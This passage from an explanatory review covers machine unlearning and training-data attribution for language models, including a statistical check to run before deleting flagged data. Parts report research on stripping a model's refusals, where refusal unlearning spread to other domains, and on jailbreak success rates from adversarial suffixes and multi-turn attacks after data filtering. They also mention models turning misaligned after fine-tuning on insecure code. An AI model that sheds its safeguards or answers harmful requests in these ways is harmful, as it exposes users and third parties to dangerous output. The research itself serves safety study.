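Some facts in the forget set are harder to remove than others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested four language models on facts about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they drew a network linking names that appear together in the source text. They scored each prompt by adding up the names it mentions, counting each name for less the further it is from the network's central figures.

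Before unlearning, the models answered more accurately when the prompt had a high score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Unlearning each subject by training the models to give generic answers weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retained text, reversed the correlation in all eight combinations of model and subject, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so the models tended to answer less accurately about better-connected facts.

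Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those facts damages it again. Dolgova and Stich's analysis is consistent with this, since an input that overlaps with many deleted examples can receive error from all of them. Well-connected facts outside the forget set would plausibly suffer too, but the study tested only facts within it.

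The correlation of −0.25 is modest, accounting for only about 6% of the variation. To test for causation, the researchers rewrote prompts to name more or fewer people while asking the same thing. After gradient ascent, raising the score of low-scoring prompts reduced correct answers from 13% to 4%, and lowering the score of high-scoring prompts increased them from 37% to 62%. Both changes fit the reversed correlation, but it doesn't explain why the high-scoring prompts drew more correct answers than the low-scoring ones before the rewriting. Adding or removing names can also give the model different hints, so the rewriting may have changed more than the score.

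### Removing refusals in one domain

Unlearning can also spread when the target is a behaviour. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, wanted models to stop refusing requests in one domain, as a developer might for a specialised product. Their forget set consisted of the models' own refusals to several hundred prompts in that domain, rather than flagged documents from the training data. They used negative preference optimization, a method that makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model and tends to do less general damage than plain gradient ascent.

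The table shows the percentage of test prompts that two 7-billion-parameter models refused after the researchers unlearned refusals in the domain they called safety. In the third and sixth columns, the training also included ordinary harmless conversations and refusals from the other domains.

| Domain | Mistral, original | Unlearned | With retain data | Qwen, original | Unlearned | With retain data |
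|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

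Refusals fell in every other domain. The retain data fully restored Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity but recovered only 30% of the loss on bias. In Qwen it recovered about half of the loss on cybersecurity and none of the loss on privacy. MMLU scores fell by only 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen after the original unlearning, so a general knowledge test would not have revealed the problem.

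How far the damage spread depended on which refusals were unlearned. When Mushtaq and colleagues made Mistral unlearn cybersecurity refusals, refusals in the safety domain fell from 94% to 64%, but no other domain lost more than about six points. The original model's internal features followed the same pattern, with its representation of cybersecurity overlapping mainly with safety and its representation of safety overlapping with every other domain. Two targets are too few to establish a rule, and "safety" may have been a broader category than cybersecurity.

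This experiment also lacks a retrained reference, which should be a model given the same safety training without any refusals in the target domain. Such a model might also refuse less in other domains, because examples of refusal in one domain probably help teach refusal in others. The researchers cite evidence that a single internal direction controls refusal across many subjects. Some of the spread to other domains might therefore occur even with perfect unlearning.

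### Protecting the neighbours

Dolgova and Stich's remedy is to replace the false labels with approximations of the retrained model's predictions. Those predictions would be the ideal labels, but obtaining them requires retraining. The approximations come from a "local teacher", a small network trained on the 1,000 retained pictures that most resemble the forget set. The teacher classifies the deleted pictures, and the full model then trains on the teacher's probabilities for those pictures and on the true labels of the retained ones.

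The teacher recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, and the retrained model recognised 47.4%. After unlearning, the full model recognised 53.4% of the deleted couches, 97.4% of the retained ones and 43.0% of new ones. It differed from the retrained model by an average of 4.9 percentage points across these three measures, while the closest existing method differed by 12.4. The procedure took about a seventh as long as retraining.

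The method depended on choosing the right neighbours. A teacher trained on 1,000 random retained pictures recognised almost none of the deleted couches, and the resulting model's accuracy on them fell to 20%, well below the retrained model's. A teacher built on the original network's internal features recognised too many of them, 98.5%, because those features already contained information about the deleted pictures.

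The remedy worked less well when 90% of the couch images were deleted. It still came closest to retraining, but the model recognised only 75.6% of the remaining couches, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model. The forget sets were also fairly uniform, and a mixed set might need several teachers.

Developers can also train more often on the retained examples most at risk. *What Should LLMs Forget* ranks retained examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's internal features. The nearest example gets the largest sampling weight, and the weight falls linearly to the normal level at the edge of a chosen neighbourhood. The ranking hardly changed during unlearning, so a developer needs to compute it only once.

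The researchers tested this sampling on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. The last row shows how much forgotten knowledge adversarial prompts could still extract.

| Score | Original model | PPO, even sampling | PPO, neighbours favoured | GRPO, even sampling | GRPO, neighbours favoured |
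|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts (higher is better) | 87.6 | 61.6 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 71.1 |
| Forgotten facts, all tests (lower is better) | 76.9 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| Forgotten facts, adversarial prompts (lower is better) | 74.7 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |

Favouring neighbouring facts recovered about a quarter of the lost knowledge about them, with almost no change in the overall forgetting score. But adversarial prompts then extracted more of the forgotten knowledge, perhaps because training on related facts preserves some of the shared knowledge. The comparison is again only with the original model.

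*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents HAMU, a method that adjusts each update according to how strongly forgetting conflicts with retention. HAMU computes one gradient on a batch of deleted examples and another on a batch of retained ones. The developer sets how much the loss on the deleted examples must rise at each step, at minimum. HAMU then finds the step that, by a linear approximation, achieves this rise with the least harm to performance on the retained batch.

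Suppose both gradients have length 1, and the required rise is half of what a step straight along the forget gradient would achieve, as in the researchers' usual settings. The method then depends on the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

- Below −0.5, ordinary training on the retained batch already raises the forget loss enough, so HAMU does only that.
- Between −0.5 and 0.87, HAMU mixes in the forget gradient, and the step can still improve performance on the retained batch.
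- Above 0.87, no small step can achieve the required forgetting without harming the retained batch, so HAMU stops.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, mainly by measuring how much the loss changed from the original model. In the image test, they made the forget set progressively more like the retained data. When three-quarters of the forget set was a random mixture of other pictures, only HAMU improved forgetting or retention by a worthwhile amount without harming the other. When all of it was random, the version that guarantees forgetting also damaged the retained data. The researchers had switched off the stopping rule to show this damage.

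HAMU protects the average retained example in a batch, but the batch may not include the forget set's neighbours. If only 1% of the retained data resembles the forget set, the two gradients can look compatible even when a step harms that 1%. Drawing the retained batch from the forget set's nearest neighbours would make the stopping rule more sensitive to such damage, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

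## Can the side effects be predicted before the data are deleted?

In a linear regression, the exact deletion formula predicts the side effects. For a neural network, the only exact method is to retrain without the data. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) points out that testing one example this way takes a full pretraining run, and a corpus can hold billions of examples. Developers therefore rely on estimates.

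### What changes in a neural network

Training a neural network can give a different solution on each run, unlike least squares, which has a single solution. The effect of a deletion is therefore an average over training runs, and comparing one run with the data to one run without it can be misleading.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on many random subsets of the training data, using several seeds for each subset. They then divided the variance in the output due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a typical test input, this ratio was 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where the seed therefore affected the output more than the choice of training images did.

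Influence functions also need the inverse of a curvature matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so its matrix would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take up about 60 petabytes.

### Scoring examples by their gradients

Gradient-based attribution keeps the influence formula but compresses everything in it. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, do this in three steps:

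1. Multiply each training example's gradient by random matrices, which shrinks it but roughly preserves how similar it is to other gradients.
2. Store the shrunken gradient for each layer as the product of two short vectors, or the sum of a few such products.
3. Approximate the curvature using only the directions in which the gradients vary most.

To estimate an example's influence on a test input, LoRIF combines the stored gradient with the test input's gradient. Preparing 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for a 7-billion-parameter model took about three days, but scoring them all against 1,000 test inputs took under eight minutes. A developer could therefore check many test groups in little extra time. Simpler methods such as TracIn leave out the curvature and add up products of gradients from several points in training.

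All these methods take gradients from a model, so a developer who wants to filter data before training has to use a smaller or earlier one.

### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

*Datamodels* (2022) describes another route, which treats training as a black box. The developer retrains a model on many random subsets of the data and records its output on a test input each time. A regression then predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset:

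**predicted output = Σ τ_i, summed over the examples i in the subset.**

The weight τ_i estimates how much including example i changes the output. Estimating a weight for every example takes a great many training runs, but a developer interested in only 20 topics or sources could fit one weight for each.

Researchers test both kinds of estimate with the linear datamodeling score. Li, Le and colleagues drew 100 random subsets, each with half the training data, and trained five GPT-2 models on each. They averaged the five models' outputs on each test passage and predicted that average by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over the test passages. A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order.

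LoRIF scored 0.34 at best, and a more exact method called EK-FAC scored 0.39 but took 20 hours to score 487 passages. Random variation between runs explains part of the shortfall. If λ is the noise ratio that Vary and colleagues measured and R is the number of runs per subset, then for an ordinary correlation

**measured score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/R).**

With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, even perfect predictions would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

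### Why a good ranking can give the wrong size

A developer deciding whether a filter is safe needs to know how large the side effects will be. A rank correlation doesn't measure this, because it stays the same if every prediction is ten times too small. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about rank correlations in general. In Koh and colleagues' earlier work with logistic regressions, the predictions ranked the effects nearly correctly but estimated their sizes poorly.

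The linear datamodeling score also tests an unusual kind of deletion. Deleting a random half of the data removes about half of the text on every topic, whereas a filter may remove nearly all the text on one topic. If 20 documents describe a laboratory technique, the chance that a random half leaves out all of them is about one in a million, so the score almost never tests the case in which masking matters most.

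Even finding the relevant documents is harder when many of them teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. With one document per fact, the gradient-based method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of those documents appeared in its top 50.

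Part of the problem is that a model's gradient on a word shrinks as the model becomes confident about it. If the model gives the correct word a probability of p, then

**gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.**

The factor 1 − p corresponds to the residual in a regression, where an outlier that the line fits closely also gets a small influence score. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

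Retraining without the whole group avoids adding up individual scores. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) approximates this retraining for image generators by unlearning one group at a time, which was about 100 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10. It identified the group that contributed most to a picture more reliably than similarity or individual scores did. It is riskier for predicting side effects, because unlearning adds its own errors, often on inputs close to the deleted group.

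### 2,550 runs of GPT-2

Li, Le and colleagues also compared their estimates with what happened when they actually deleted single examples. They took 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and picked 50 at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, every run had the same starting weights and the same order of examples. When they removed a passage, they left its place in the batch empty so that the other passages didn't move.

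Each deletion's actual effect was measured as the change in loss on each of 487 test passages, averaged over the seeds. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of the 50 deletions, computed for each passage and then averaged, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the shrunken gradients in full.

A correlation of 0.4 is useful for sorting examples but far too low to predict what deleting a particular one will do. The confidence interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test passages, so a different set of 50 deletions might give a result outside it. The test also does not measure whether the estimated effects were the right size.

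The scores were better at sorting large groups. In a separate experiment with the full corpus of 232,585 passages, the researchers removed the training passages that scored highest or lowest for each of ten test passages. Removing the top 10% raised perplexity on the test passage by 7.9, while removing the bottom 10% lowered it by 2.7. The models with less data also trained for fewer steps, which probably accounts for some of the rise, but the fall is more impressive because it happened despite the shorter training.

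### Choosing the output to predict

An influence estimate always measures the effect on a particular output, usually the loss, which may not be the behaviour a developer worries about. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much the choice of output matters, using a logistic regression on pictures of clothes. They calculated exactly how one training step on each example would change the model's output on a test picture, so there was no approximation error.

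Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss gave quite a different order from ranking them by their effect on the logit (the model's raw score for the correct class). The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.41, where 1 means identical. Using the margin (the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class) instead of the logit raised the agreement with the loss ranking to 0.75.

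The choice of output also matters for language models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation copied from a different question. They then used several attribution methods to look for the faulty examples, and scored them on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.10 and perfect detection gets 1. The methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding wrong answers when the output was the answer margin, but 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where one method scored 0.60 with it and 0.24 with the answer margin.

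A developer forecasting side effects therefore has to choose an output that matches each one. For the pictures of chief executives that OpenAI's filter skewed, a suitable output would be the difference in the model's loss between pictures of female executives and pictures of male ones. The average loss on both could stay the same even if the model stopped producing pictures of female executives.

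### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make a language model easier to trick into answering harmful requests. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to look for the examples responsible in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples, and to choose which to delete.

They simplified LoRIF by dropping the curvature and using only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3 0.6B. Scoring every example against a collection of unsafe responses took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses and fine-tuned four larger models on the rest. For comparison, they instead removed a random 20% or the 20% that a language model judged least safe from the text alone.

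The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker added an optimized string of characters to each. The last column gives the four models' average score on six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, maths, coding and medicine.

| Data removed | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 | 32.8 |
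| Random 20% | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 | 33.6 |
| 20% chosen by content | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 | 34.0 |
| 20% chosen by gradient | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 | 34.2 |

The gradient filter gave the lowest attack rate on every model, while the content filter did little better than removing nothing. The gradient filter also did best against a second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over a conversation. Capability didn't decline. Most of the apparent gain comes from Qwen, whose results without filtering varied widely between seeds. The comparison is fair, with equal training steps, three seeds and a random deletion of the same size.

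The scores did not show when to stop deleting data. On Llama 1B, removing 5%, 10% and 20% of the data by gradient lowered the attack rate to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3%, but removing 40% raised it to 39.0%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter that removes too much data starts to delete examples that support safety. Even at 20%, their filter removed 39% of a subset that contains refusals of harmful requests.

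*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in tests that hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Attribution methods became much worse at finding the unsafe examples when the harmless data included safe replies to toxic prompts. In some of the tests, a simple classifier did at least as well as attribution.

The gradient filter also removed English examples about 1.5 times as often as non-English ones in one multilingual subset, and about 1.7 times as often in another. Reddy and colleagues don't report capability by language, so they could have missed a side effect specific to some languages.

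### Do small models predict large ones?

The side effects can be predicted for large changes in the training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, such as Wikipedia alone or web text selected to suit a particular test. Across these datasets, the losses of 57-million-parameter models closely tracked those of 760-million-parameter models, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The losses of 40-million-parameter models still tracked those of the large models well on four of the six test sets, but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which ask factual questions.

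The small models' losses were informative even on tests where their answers were no better than guesses, so a developer using small models should measure loss as well as accuracy.

Swapping Wikipedia for web text changes a model far more than deleting 5% of a corpus does, and 760 million parameters is small by current standards. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test whether small models predict the effect of a modest deletion on a rare group. The filtering experiments with several model sizes offer some indirect evidence. Performance fell on the same kinds of input at every size, but in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models the damage grew with size. Small models may therefore show which neighbouring subjects a deletion will affect but underestimate the damage. Training models of two or three sizes would show whether the damage grows with size.

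Some effects may be undetectable using a model that hasn't trained on the data. Language models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients linked the code to those answers by counting how often an insecure example scored higher than a secure one. In a Mistral model, this happened 87% of the time after fine-tuning on the insecure code but only 43% of the time before, slightly less than chance. In a Qwen model, it happened 60% of the time after fine-tuning and 55% before. A developer who scores new data with an old model could miss a connection like this.

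### A check before deletion

Suppose a safety filter flags 5% of a corpus. The easiest check is to compare removal rates across dialects, topics, languages and the groups of people mentioned. If the filter would remove 15% of the text in one dialect, the developer should read a sample to see whether the flags and the dialect labels are correct. The amount of text that would remain also matters.

The developer then collects test questions for the groups at risk, chooses an output for each question and adds up the flagged documents' influence scores for that output. Repeating this with many random sets of documents, each the same size as the flagged set, shows which sums are unusually large. The sums only help the developer decide which groups to test most thoroughly. A small sum doesn't prove that a group is safe, because each flagged document may have little influence while similar ones remain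 in the data.

The main test is to train small models for the same number of steps on three versions of the corpus: the full data, the filtered data, and the data after a random deletion of as many tokens as the filter removed. Suppose their accuracy on questions in the dialect is 62%, 59.5% and 61.5% respectively. The filter lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and random deletion lowers it by 0.5, so the other two points are due to what the filter removed.

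Whether a two-point drop can be distinguished from chance depends on how much accuracy varies between seeds and on the number of runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is one point, the difference between two averages of R runs each has a standard error of √(2/R) points. With one run each, that is 1.4 points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance. With five runs each, or 15 in all, it is 0.63 points, so the drop is more than three standard errors.

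It also depends on the number of test questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 78% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer who gives each model a different set of questions needs

**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.02² ≈ 6,500 questions per model.**

Giving both models the same questions is much more efficient, because only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong carry information. If the filtered model loses 6% of the questions and gains 4%, the models disagree on 10%, and the requirement falls to about

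**(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 2,000 questions.**

If the two models disagree on 20% of the questions, the number needed doubles to about 3,900 per group. With the 454 MMLU questions on high-school and college biology and 10% disagreement, a developer could reliably detect a drop of about four points or more. Testing 20 groups at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average. A stricter threshold that allows for this raises the requirement at 10% disagreement from 2,000 questions per group to about 3,700.

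If the drop is real, the developer can narrow the filter, add replacement text or reweight the remaining data, then run the small models again. Finally, the developer gives the full-size model the same group tests. Few developers can afford to train that model several times, but they can compare datasets by training briefly on each from a saved copy. Jiao and colleagues use 200 steps to compare ways of selecting pretraining data. Such a short run shows only the effect of deletion late in training, and the developer must do it while they still have the flagged data. When the law requires immediate erasure, they may be unable to make the comparison.
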